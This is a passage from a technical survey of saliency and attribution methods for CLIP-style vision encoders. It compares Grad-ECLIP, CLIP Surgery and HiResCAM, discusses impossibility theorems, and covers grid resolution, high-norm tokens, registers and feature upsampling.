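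Grad-ECLIP also changes the forward pass slightly. CLIP's base model has twelve heads per attention layer, but Zhao and colleagues run the last attention layer with a single head that covers all the entries. With the original heads, their maps also highlighted the object's surroundings, and separate maps for each head highlighted different regions. They prefer the cleaner single-head map. But if one head responds to the "iPod" label and another to the apple, a single set of attention weights cannot reproduce what the two heads did. The surroundings missing from the single-head map may also have affected the score.

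### CLIP Surgery

Li and colleagues' 2023 method returns to the patch similarity map and tries to repair the patch tokens. It replaces the usual attention, softmax(c QKᵀ)V, with

softmax(c VVᵀ)V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values and c is a scale. Each patch now takes information from patches whose values resemble its own. A patch of fur mostly mixes with other fur, whereas the original attention often sent it to the background.

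Li and colleagues also leave out the feed-forward networks. They compared the output of each part of the network at the class token with the prompts for objects that were in the picture. The outputs of several feed-forward networks were about as far from these prompts as those of absent objects usually are, and the last one was much further away. The full method works as follows:

1. Run the image through the original CLIP and keep the tokens x_i that enter each block i.
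2. At block 7, start a second path by adding the output of the new attention to the original tokens: x̂ = x_7 + f_7(x_7).
3. In each later block, add another output, x̂ ← x̂ + f_i(x_i), without any feed-forward network. The new attention always takes its input from the original path.
4. Compare the patch tokens at the end of the second path with every prompt, which gives a similarity m_it for patch i and prompt t.
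5. Subtract what the prompts have in common.

The paper describes the last step in terms of features, but summing over the entries of the vectors reduces it to

S_it = m_it − (1/N) Σ_u ω_u m_iu,

where N is the number of prompts and ω_u is larger for prompts that match the whole picture better. Each patch loses its weighted average similarity to all the prompts. Li and colleagues introduced this step because even an empty prompt produced a map with much the same stray spots as the real prompts.

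As with maps for softmax probabilities, the result depends on which other prompts the user chose. Suppose the patch with the paper label scores 0.20 for "apple" and 0.26 for "iPod". If the two prompts have equal weight, subtracting the average of 0.23 leaves −0.03 for "apple" and +0.03 for "iPod". A patch of wall that scores 0.22 for both drops to zero. With a single prompt, the formula would reduce the whole map to zero, so Li and colleagues subtract the map for an empty prompt instead.

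| Method | What it reads | Forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on an earlier block | Patch tokens and averaged gradients | Unchanged |
| Patch similarity map | Patch tokens that CLIP discards | Unchanged |
| Attention relevance propagation | Attention weights and their gradients, all layers | Unchanged |
| LeGrad | Gradients of attention weights, all layers | Layers unchanged, but with extra scores that CLIP never outputs |
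| Grad-ECLIP | Values, gradients and query-key matches in the last attention layer | Last attention layer runs with one head |
| CLIP Surgery | Patch tokens from a second path | Original path unchanged, but the map comes from the second path |

### Does a modified pass still explain CLIP?

Li and colleagues say they want to explain the original CLIP, and that additional models, extra layers or fine-tuning would defeat that purpose. Their method, CLIP Surgery, needs no training, and every weight in its second path comes from CLIP. Zhao and colleagues object that changing the architecture makes an explanation less interpretable, even when the weights stay frozen.

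Because CLIP Surgery reuses CLIP's weights, its map cannot contain anything that a newly trained layer has learned. But what a network computes depends on its operations as well as its weights. Changing the query and key weights in CLIP's last block would make the class token draw on different patches and would generally change the similarity score. CLIP Surgery's map for a single prompt would stay exactly the same, because the second path ignores those weights and takes its input from before the block. Changing the last feed-forward network would also generally change the score but not the map. The map is therefore not a dependable record of what the score depends on.

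Li and colleagues' reason for dropping the feed-forward networks has a similar weakness. If these networks push the class token away from the correct prompt, they lower CLIP's score, and a full explanation of the score has to include that effect.

Their experiments also suggest that the modified layers cannot replace the original model. When they used the new attention in several blocks without keeping the original path, the background again scored above the object, which they attributed to instability. The second path works because the original one keeps supplying it with normal tokens. CLIP's predictions still come from the original path, so its unchanged accuracy is not evidence for or against the map.

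A map from a modified pass describes the unmodified model only if the modified pass responds as CLIP does when parts of the picture change. Producing the same score for the same picture is not enough, because two functions can give the same output while depending on different inputs, as f(x, y) = x and g(x, y) = y do when x and y are both 1.

That condition can be tested without settling where the map came from. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, judge an explanation by how well it predicts the original model's scores for masked inputs. For a set M of patches and words that remain visible, the prediction is

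ν̂(M) = e₀ + Σ_i e_i + Σ_ij e_ij,

where e_i is the contribution of one visible patch or word and e_ij is the extra contribution of a visible pair. The explanation is faithful if ν̂(M) stays close to the real similarity score over many random masks. An ordinary heat map has no pair terms, so these count as zero. Its values are also not scaled to match the score, so Baniecki and colleagues compare only how the prediction and the score rank the masked inputs.

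By this standard, Zhao and colleagues' objection shows that the way CLIP Surgery's maps are made gives little reason to trust them, but it does not prove the maps wrong. They have to be tested on the original model. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, CLIP Surgery did about as well as Grad-ECLIP when they added pixels in the order the map ranked them, but worse when they deleted pixels in that order.

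The objection also applies, though less strongly, to Grad-ECLIP, which uses a single head and softened attention but takes gradients of a score close to CLIP's. An unmodified forward pass does not guarantee a faithful map either. In Baniecki and colleagues' comparison, the rankings from attention relevance propagation had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the real rankings.

Moeller and colleagues avoid modifying the model at all. They move gradually from a black image to the picture and from a blank text to the caption, and add up the gradients of both encoders along the way. This gives a value for every pair of a patch and a word. Apart from numerical error, the values add up to

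f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b),

where f is the score, a is the picture, b is the caption, and r_a and r_b are the black image and the blank text. The sum equals the score itself only if the three comparisons with a blank input are close to zero. Moeller and colleagues also usually start from the second-to-last layer, where each token already contains information from elsewhere in the picture. They warn that such tokens no longer belong strictly to one position, which is equally true of the tokens that Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery use.

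### Encoders that pool by attention

In SigLIP, the learned query q of the pooling layer takes the place of a class token, and the pooled result is

Σ_i a_i W_V z_i, with a = softmax(q · W_K z_i / √d),

where W_K and W_V turn each token into a key and a value. The patch tokens of the last block therefore affect the score and have gradients, so Grad-CAM no longer has to move to an earlier block. They still have no training that would make them match text directly, because the pooling layer stands in between.

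The supplement to the 2025 conference version of *LeGrad* describes how to adapt several methods to SigLIP. Attention relevance propagation treats the pooling layer as a decoder with one query and combines that layer's attention with the relevance matrix of the earlier layers. LeGrad applies the pooling layer to the tokens of every block and takes gradients with respect to the pooling attention. LeGrad departs further from the model's own computation with SigLIP than with CLIP, because SigLIP's pooling layer was trained only on the tokens of the last block.

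Grad-ECLIP needs little change, since its formula requires only a query, keys and values. Zhao and colleagues had already applied it to the attention pooling in CLIP's convolutional encoders. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) extends attention- and gradient-based methods made for CLIP to SigLIP-2, the successor to SigLIP. It also measures how much each word in the prompt adds to the value of each patch, by hiding different combinations of words and recomputing the map each time. These contributions and the map computed with every word hidden add up exactly to the original map, so any error in the original map carries over to them.

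According to the *LeGrad* supplement, every method tested on SigLIP highlighted certain background regions regardless of the prompt. *LeGrad* corrects for this by computing a second map for the prompt "a photo of" and setting the first map to zero wherever the second exceeds 0.8. This makes sense for comparing prompts, because a region that raises every score equally does not change which prompt scores highest. It makes less sense for explaining a single SigLIP score, which determines its own yes-or-no probability. If such a region raises the score for "apple", it also raises that probability, so a map without it is incomplete.

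Masking avoids these adaptations because it needs only the scores and works with any kind of pooling. Baniecki and colleagues' 2025 method encodes many masked versions of the image and the text separately, then scores every pairing of a masked image with a masked text. They use roughly two million scores per explanation, which about 1,450 masked versions of each would give. A regression then finds the contributions e_i and e_ij that best predict these scores. They applied the method to CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP-2 without changing the models.

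The pair terms can reveal links between individual words and image patches that a single heat map for the whole caption would hide. In one example, the strongest link between the caption and the picture was between the word "doll" and a patch with the word "dollar" written on it.

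## What can be proved about activation maps

A class activation map gives each channel one weight for the whole image, but later layers may treat some positions very differently from others. When they do, simple arithmetic shows that the map can highlight regions the model did not use.

### One weight for the whole image

Take a network whose last convolutional layer has a single channel with activations [[3, 1], [0, 3]], and suppose the rest of the network computes the score as twice the top left cell. The score is 6, and the other three cells have no effect on it. The gradients are [[2, 0], [0, 0]], which average 0.5, so the Grad-CAM map before rescaling is

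0.5 × [[3, 1], [0, 3]] = [[1.5, 0.5], [0, 1.5]].

The bottom right cell is as red as the top left one, although the score would still be 6 if the bottom right activation were 0 or 100. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gets [[6, 0], [0, 0]], which is correct.

Averaging can also hide cells that affect the score. If the score were twice the top left cell minus twice the bottom right cell, the gradients of 2 and −2 would average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map would be blank. HiResCAM would give [[6, 0], [0, −6]].

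Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed HiResCAM to fix it. They point out that Grad-CAM can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the sign of a channel's whole pattern. If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, as many ordinary classifiers do, the flaw disappears and HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM.

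### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for convolutional networks that end in one fully connected layer, which multiplies every activation by its own weight and adds up the results:

s = b + Σ_k Σ_ij w_k(i, j) A_k(i, j).

Here b is a constant and w_k(i, j) is the weight for channel k at row i and column j. The gradient of s with respect to each activation is simply its weight, so the HiResCAM map is

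H(i, j) = Σ_k w_k(i, j) A_k(i, j),

and its cells add up to s − b. Each cell's value is exactly how much the score would fall if all the activations in that cell became zero. This holds only at the last convolutional layer, and only before ReLU and rescaling.

Draelos and Carin trained two such networks on photographs of 20 kinds of object and measured the distance between each map and the true contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero, as the proof guarantees.

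In this experiment, Grad-CAM's maps looked more plausible than the other method's but were less faithful. Paid raters compared 250 pairs of maps, and for most kinds of object they more often picked Grad-CAM's as bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with human-drawn outlines, by 31.8% to 29.1% in one network and 29.4% to 28.9% in the other.

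The guarantee can fail if the network has a second fully connected layer. Suppose two cells each have an activation of 3, and the later layers add them but cap the total at 4. The score is 4, and tiny changes to either cell don't change it, so both gradients are zero and the HiResCAM map is blank. Yet removing one cell would lower the score to 3, and removing both would lower it to 0.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to CLIP

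CLIP's convolutional encoders use attention pooling instead of a fixed set of weights. The attention weights depend on the features, so a change in one cell affects the weight of every other cell.

An invented example with two cells shows the effect. Each cell has one feature, 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The pooling layer uses these numbers both as the values it averages and as the scores that the softmax turns into weights. The weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0 = 1.76. HiResCAM assigns the first cell 2.18, more than the whole output, because raising its feature would also increase its weight. It assigns the second cell 0, even though removing that cell would raise the output to 2 by giving the first cell all the weight.

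Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved more generally that multiplying gradients by activations fails to preserve the total in two parts of a transformer. One is attention, where the total is off by an amount that depends on how the attention scores vary together with the token vectors. The other is layer normalization, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. There, the fraction of the total that survives is

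ε / (ε + variance),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only one part in 100,000 survives. The positive and negative credits cancel almost completely, for much the same reason as they do for a cosine.

The cosine similarity alone would invalidate the guarantee for CLIP. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the image vector, so the cells of a HiResCAM map would sum to zero whatever the score, even if CLIP pooled its features with fixed weights and no constant term.

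Ali and colleagues address this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants when computing gradients. In the two-cell case, this gives the first cell 1.76 and makes the total correct. The second cell still gets 0 because the method now ignores the attention that the second cell takes from the first.

One part of HiResCAM's guarantee holds for any network. If a cell cannot affect the score, its gradient is zero, and so is its value in the map. This helps little with attention pooling, where every cell can affect the score at least slightly by changing how much attention the other cells receive.

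### A classifier that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied the one-weight flaw in ordinary classifiers that could not use part of the image. They began with a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, each of which produces a channel, followed by ReLU, a pooling step and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, so that half cannot affect the score, and all other weights are random numbers with an average of zero. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell is at least

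((V − 20) / √V) × c × ‖m‖,

where m is the patch of the image that the cell covers and c is a positive number that is the same for every cell. In plain words, Grad-CAM is expected to highlight any part of the picture that is not black, including the half the network cannot see.

The channel weights are random, so the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. Before ReLU, the expected value is zero in both halves.

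A theorem about random weights is weak evidence about trained networks, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a realistic network. They used a version of VGG16, a well-known classifier that ends in three fully connected layers, and trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last convolutional layer has 14 rows of cells, and the researchers fixed the next layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero. The top five rows still receive some information from further down the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the prediction. The network still ranked the right class first for 66.5% of test images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

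Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of pictures, each with one picture for each of 100 kinds of animal. In the first set, STACK-MIX, the top 170 pixel rows of each picture come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same kind of animal. For the second set, STACK-GEN, they prompted an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another of its kind, then cropped the pictures so that one of the animals lay mostly in the invisible region.

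Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the activity in this region by taking the square root of the sum of the map's squared values there and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100, including those for Opti-CAM, a method they added in a 2025 version of the paper.

| Method | Source of the channel weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
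| Grad-CAM | Averaged gradients | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | Rescaled gradients | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted average of positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| ScoreCAM | Scores of masked pictures | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | Change in score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Optimization | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern across channels, ignoring the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
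| HiResCAM | None (a separate gradient for each cell) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's sum of squares lies in the invisible region, so these scores are not percentages of the map's total. A uniform map would score about 49. Grad-CAM's error is therefore moderate on average, though it varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on the first set. EigenCAM did worse than a uniform map would.

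ScoreCAM and AblationCAM did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, although they compute their weights by running the network on altered inputs instead of using gradients. Better weights cannot solve the problem as long as each channel has a single weight for the whole image. If a channel responds to fur and raises the score because of the upper animal, its weight also applies to the lower animal's fur. The test pictures bring out this error by placing a second animal of the same kind where it cannot affect the score, so the error may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

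HiResCAM never highlighted the invisible region because the gradients are zero in all nine blocked rows, so the map has to be blank there. This result does not follow from HiResCAM's proof, which does not cover a network with three fully connected layers. The blocked rows lie over the bottom 64% of the picture, but only the bottom 24% is invisible to the network. Pixels between those two boundaries can still affect the score through the cells above them, yet HiResCAM leaves most of that band blank too.

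### What this means for contrastive encoders

Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test any contrastive encoders, so their scores don't estimate how wrong a CLIP map is, but the underlying arithmetic applies to CLIP's convolutional encoders. If two cells are equally active in a channel, Grad-CAM, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM assign them equal credit for it, even if the pooling layer gives one of them ten times as much attention. The same problem affects Grad-CAM on an earlier block of a transformer.

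Suppose CLIP is given a photo of an apple labeled "iPod", with the same word on a box in the background. Even if the attention pooling gives the box little weight, a Grad-CAM map for "iPod" could still highlight both words. A highlighted region therefore doesn't prove that the encoder used that region. Attention relevance propagation, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP avoid this flaw because they compute a separate value for each patch, but none has a guarantee like HiResCAM's for CLIP's score.

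The experiment would be easy to adapt to CLIP by blocking the pooling layer's attention to the bottom rows of cells. The model could not use that part of the image, so anything the map highlighted there would be an error. This would still test an altered model, and it would measure how often a method highlights unusable regions but not how well it ranks the usable ones.

### Impossibility results

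Some proofs cover whole families of methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only the importance values can work out how a model would respond to changes in a feature, such as a pixel or a group of pixels. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the values add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for a chosen baseline, such as a black image.
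- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

Two popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the path from the baseline to the input, and SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to every possible combination of the others.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the model must come from a class that can combine any behaviour within that range with linear behaviour outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

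One pixel is enough to see the problem. Its brightness is 1 and the baseline is black, so completeness fixes its importance at f(1) − f(0), where f is the model's output. Consider four models:

| Model's output | Importance | Responds to slight darkening? |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the brightness | 1 | Yes |
| Rises from 0 to 1 by brightness 0.8, then stays flat | 1 | No |
| Always 1 | 0 | No |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 by brightness 0.5, then rises back to 1 | 0 | Yes |

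Importances of 0 and 1 are each compatible with both answers. The general proof works the same way. However the model behaves near the input, one can adjust its behaviour further away to give the importance any chosen value.

Therefore, no test that uses only these values can guarantee better results than random guessing. If a test flags every sensitive model at least 90% of the time, it also flags some insensitive models about 90% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to shortcuts, such as a watermark on an X-ray. One cannot tell from the values alone whether the model reacts to changes in the watermark.

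This is a worst-case result, so the values can still be meaningful. In the one-pixel example, the importance is exactly how much the output would fall if the pixel turned black. That reading becomes unreliable when many features interact. The theorem also does not rule out simpler methods for easier questions. The plain gradient shows whether a model responds to a small enough change, whereas complete and linear methods can fail even at this because they also depend on the model's behavior near the baseline.

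Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained models, using small convolutional classifiers and three sets of simple images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether importance values from SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and two other methods predicted the effect on the output. All five methods did about as well as guessing. This is limited evidence about heat maps, because changing one pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier's output and people read heat maps by region.

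The theorem does not directly cover most class activation maps, because it assumes completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM as lacking completeness, and HiResCAM as having it only under certain conditions. Falling outside an impossibility theorem does not make Grad-CAM or ScoreCAM reliable. HiResCAM, where it is exact, falls outside the theorem for a better reason. The proof needs a network that can change its behaviour further away from the input being explained, and a network that is linear after its last convolutional layer cannot do this.

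Among the methods for CLIP, the theorem comes closest to covering the one by Moeller and colleagues, which extends Integrated Gradients to two encoders and assigns a value to each pair of a patch and a word. These values add up to a known combination of scores, but that does not guarantee that they predict how the score would respond to a smaller change in a patch.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related theorem, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated.

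Draelos and Carin hold that only a proof can establish that an explanation method is faithful to a given type of model. Bilodeau and colleagues offer a way to answer specific questions without such a method, which is to run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. If the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the feature, n random trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with a probability of at least

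1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the largest change tried and ε is the smallest effect that counts. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials on one pixel give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for a watermark of ten pixels. Treating the whole "iPod" label as one feature that is either visible or covered would take only two runs of CLIP, but the result would then depend on what covers the label.

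## How small a region a map can separate

A map can single out the "iPod" label on the apple only if the encoder's grid is fine enough to put the label and the fruit in different cells. This limit is hard to see in the finished picture because the program enlarges a small grid of numbers into a smooth overlay. *FeatUp* gives the grid size for a standard ResNet-50, and Chen and colleagues give the sizes for several versions of CLIP. In a transformer's name, the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels.

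| CLIP encoder | Input width in pixels | Grid | Share of the image per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 7 × 7 | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 7 × 7 | 2.0% |
| RN50x16 (a larger ResNet) | 384 | 12 × 12 | 0.69% |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 14 × 14 | 0.51% |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 16 × 16 | 0.39% |

Programs usually enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. Enlarging a 7 × 7 map to fit a 224 × 224 image produces 50,176 pixel values, but all of them are computed from the original 49, so it adds no information.

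The smoothness can also mislead. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the reddest point always lies at the centre of a cell, wherever the evidence was within that cell. The fade from red to blue also comes from the averaging, not from the model. If one row of 32-pixel cells has the value 1 and the rows above and below have 0, the overlay shows a soft band that is 32 pixels high at half its peak. A line of text 10 pixels high and one 30 pixels high would produce the same band if they gave the cells the same values.

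### A word on an apple

Suppose a 224-pixel picture of an apple has a word on it, 60 pixels wide and 15 pixels high. In a square photograph 3,000 pixels across, the word would measure about 800 by 200 pixels before CLIP shrank the picture, so it isn't small print. It covers 1.8% of the image, slightly less than the area of one cell of the 7 × 7 grid, but it is too wide to fit in a single cell.

| Cell width | Position of the word | Cells it touches | Share of those cells it fills |
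|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | Best | 2 | 44% |
| 32 pixels | Worst | 6 | 15% |
| 16 pixels | Best | 4 | 88% |
| 16 pixels | Worst | 10 | 35% |

On the 32-pixel grid, the word can fill at most 47% of a cell, because the word is 15 pixels high and the cell is 32. The rest of the cell is apple skin, and the map has only one value for both, so a high value could mean that the encoder responded to the letters, the skin, or both. The map can still show that the middle of the apple matters more than its edge. It could also separate the word from the fruit if the word were beside it with a gap of at least 32 pixels, because no cell would then contain parts of both.

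On the 16-pixel grid, the word always fills at least half of at least two cells, so the map can give it values of its own. How clearly depends on how the word lines up with the grid. In a good position, the word fits into a single row and fills between 82% and 94% of each of four cells. Eight pixels further down, it lies across two rows and fills at most half of each of eight cells. The second case is more typical, because the word crosses a row boundary in seven out of eight positions. Shifting a picture by half a cell can therefore make the map of a word noticeably fainter, even if the word matters just as much to the score.

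### Evidence from outside the cell

In a convolutional encoder, a cell's value depends on the pixels underneath it and on a much larger area around them, which the arithmetic so far has left out. The whole area is called the cell's receptive field. A 3 × 3 filter on a grid of cells 32 pixels wide combines each cell with its neighbours on all sides, so each such layer widens the receptive field by 64 pixels. For example, in the classifier that Taimeskhanov and colleagues made to ignore part of the image, the five usable rows of cells covered 80 rows of pixels but received input from 170.

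ResNet-50 is much deeper than that classifier, and a cell in its last layer can receive input from most of a 224-pixel image. *FeatUp* (2024), which introduces a method for sharpening feature maps, gives this as the reason such networks do not locate objects precisely. A cell beside the "iPod" label can respond to the label without covering any of it.

In a transformer, attention mixes information between patch tokens from the first block on. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2023) found an extreme form of this mixing, mainly studying DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. About 2% of the patch tokens at its output had norms roughly ten times as large as the rest. These tokens mostly lay in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize patches with little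 useful content and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on other models, including a base-sized OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP). They trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single token:

| Prediction from one OpenCLIP token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
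|---|---|---|
| Class of the whole image (correct) | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| Pixels of the token's own patch (error) | 573 | 984 |
| Position of the patch (exactly right) | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Position of the patch (average error) | 3.9 patches | 6.4 patches |

The first two rows fit the explanation well because a high-norm token contains more information about the whole image and less about its own patch. The position results are mixed. High-norm tokens gave the exact position slightly more often, but their average error was larger than the 5.4 patches from always guessing the centre.

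High-norm tokens are also only loosely tied to their patches. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from each of 1,000 pictures, with the second shifted one patch across and one down. The patches in the overlap contained identical pixels, so only their surroundings and their positions in the crop differed. Ro and colleagues measured how far the class token's attention in the last layer moved relative to the content of the picture. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, attention to high-norm tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patches, or about 86 pixels, while attention to the other tokens moved by an average of 2.5 patches. In ViT-L/14, the averages were 4.4 and 1.3 patches.

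A red spot over a patch of sky may therefore mark where the encoder stored information from elsewhere in the image. The spot isn't necessarily an error, because deleting the sky's token in a late layer might lower the score a lot. But painting over the sky in the photograph might just lead the encoder to use another patch. People usually want to know how regions of the photograph affect the score, which a map computed from tokens doesn't directly measure.

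This problem affects some methods more than others. Bousselham and colleagues report that methods that build maps from attention weights, including attention relevance propagation, pick up isolated background spots. They found that gradients were close to zero at the tokens responsible, which is one reason they gave for using gradients alone. Li and colleagues saw stray spots even with an empty prompt and attributed them to features shared between categories, but these spots may have a similar cause.

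### Registers

Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to train the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and give the model somewhere else to store global information. They trained an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with and without registers. The registers removed the high-norm tokens and barely changed zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (59.9% without, 60.1% with). But the registers did not make the patch features more useful for locating objects. A standard object discovery method succeeded on 38.8% of images in one dataset without registers and 37.1% with them, and its success rate also fell on the two other datasets. With DINOv2, registers raised the rate on the first dataset from 35.3% to 55.4%.

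Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, achieved much the same effect without retraining. They found that high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 appear after the feed-forward network of the sixth layer, where fewer than ten neurons seem to drive them. Their method works in three steps:

1. Find the neurons that are consistently most active at high-norm tokens across many images.
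2. Add one empty token to the input.
3. During each run, copy each neuron's highest activation to the empty token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The high norm moves to the extra token, and zero-shot accuracy doesn't change. Switching the neurons off without adding a token lowers accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on their activity.

The effect on OpenCLIP's attention maps was modest. Their overlap with human-drawn outlines rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%, and object discovery hardly changed. These figures measure plausibility. The maps show the class token's attention without reference to any prompt.

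A further experiment gives better evidence that a patch loses most of its own content when its token becomes high-norm and is used for storage. Jiang and colleagues moved high-norm tokens onto the written text in about 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels. The rate at which the text misled OpenAI's CLIP fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when the researchers painted over the text.

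Registers help only with this extreme case. Ordinary patch tokens still exchange information in every block, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in some attention maps that did not correspond to high-norm tokens.

### Larger inputs and sliding crops

The most direct way to get a finer grid is to give the encoder a larger picture. At 448 pixels, ViT-B/16 has 28 × 28 patches, and the word on the apple measures 120 by 30 pixels. If the original photograph is sharp enough, the extra detail comes from the encoder. But the number of token pairs in each attention layer grows sixteenfold, and the encoder was not trained at this size. Wimmer, Truong and colleagues (2025) warn in *AnyUp* that using a larger picture or cutting it into overlapping patches can push the encoder's features outside their normal range.

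*JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP's ViT-B/16 to label the pixels of photographs by comparing patches with class names. Doubling the input size lowered the overlap with the true outlines from 27.9% to 23.2% on one dataset and from 11.0% to 8.1% on another. It helped only on street scenes, where the overlap rose by 0.4 points. A larger input also changes the similarity score that the map is meant to explain. OpenAI's 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14 has 24 × 24 patches, each covering 0.17% of the image. It avoids the size mismatch because it is made for larger inputs, but it is a different model with its own scores.

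Sliding crops keep the encoder's input at its normal size. The method cuts the picture into overlapping crops, enlarges each to 224 pixels and encodes it separately. If each crop is 112 pixels wide, a 16-pixel patch covers only 8 pixels of the original picture. Separate encoding also limits mixing, because patches receive no information from outside their crop. The added detail also comes from the encoder, but it describes the encoder's response to each crop rather than to the full picture. The word fills 7% of a 112-pixel crop and 1.8% of the full picture, so it may dominate the crop's score while contributing little to the full picture's score.

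*FeatUp* also uses repeated views. It encodes several slightly shifted, flipped and zoomed versions of the picture, then fits one fine feature map that reproduces all the coarse ones when blurred. This works because of the alignment effect in the apple example. As the word crosses a grid line, the cells on either side change, and the changes reveal where its edge is. The fine map therefore recovers information from the encoder, although the fit also uses the colours of the pixels. The method assumes that features move with the picture, but the shifts that Ro and colleagues measured show that this often fails for high-norm tokens. *FeatUp* partly allows for this by giving less weight to features that the fit cannot reproduce.

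### Earlier layers

In a convolutional encoder, earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields. ResNet-50 has a 14 × 14 grid one stage before the last and a 28 × 28 grid the stage before that. A map from these layers uses information the encoder computed at that scale. But the channels respond to simpler patterns, and one weight per channel is a cruder summary of how later layers use them. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) presents a method for this problem in ordinary classifiers. Its advantage over other class activation methods grew with map resolution, which suggests that the usual weights do worst where the grid is finest.

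Using an earlier layer helps less with CLIP's transformers because every block has the same grid, which is 49 patches in a ViT-B/32. Going back a few blocks reduces the mixing of information between patches, but it cannot separate two things that share a patch.

### Learned upsamplers

A feature upsampler is a small network that takes the encoder's coarse features together with the original picture and produces a feature vector for every pixel. Most recent ones compute

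F̂(p) = Σ_q w(p, q) F(q),

where F(q) is the feature vector of coarse cell q and the weights w(p, q) are never negative and add up to one. A cell gets more weight if it is close to pixel p or if the picture looks similar in both places. For CLIP, a program can compare the new vectors with the prompt after upsampling, as *DINO Soars* (2026) points out. In Couairon and colleagues' test, their upsampler raised the overlap on the first dataset from 27.9% to 35.7%.

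The sharper outlines come mostly from the picture. In *AnchorUp*, Horikawa, Toida and colleagues (2026) trained an upsampler on the features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and then applied it unchanged to CLIP. In a segmentation test with CLIP features, it raised the overlap from 76.3% with bilinear enlargement to 80.8%. The learned part of the upsampler takes only the picture as input and was never trained on CLIP's features. It therefore cannot have learned where CLIP's evidence lies, and must have improved the result by following visible edges. Horikawa and colleagues confirm that the learned correction is concentrated on edges and fine details. In *LoftUp*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also take outlines from object masks, which they use to help build the upsampler's training targets.

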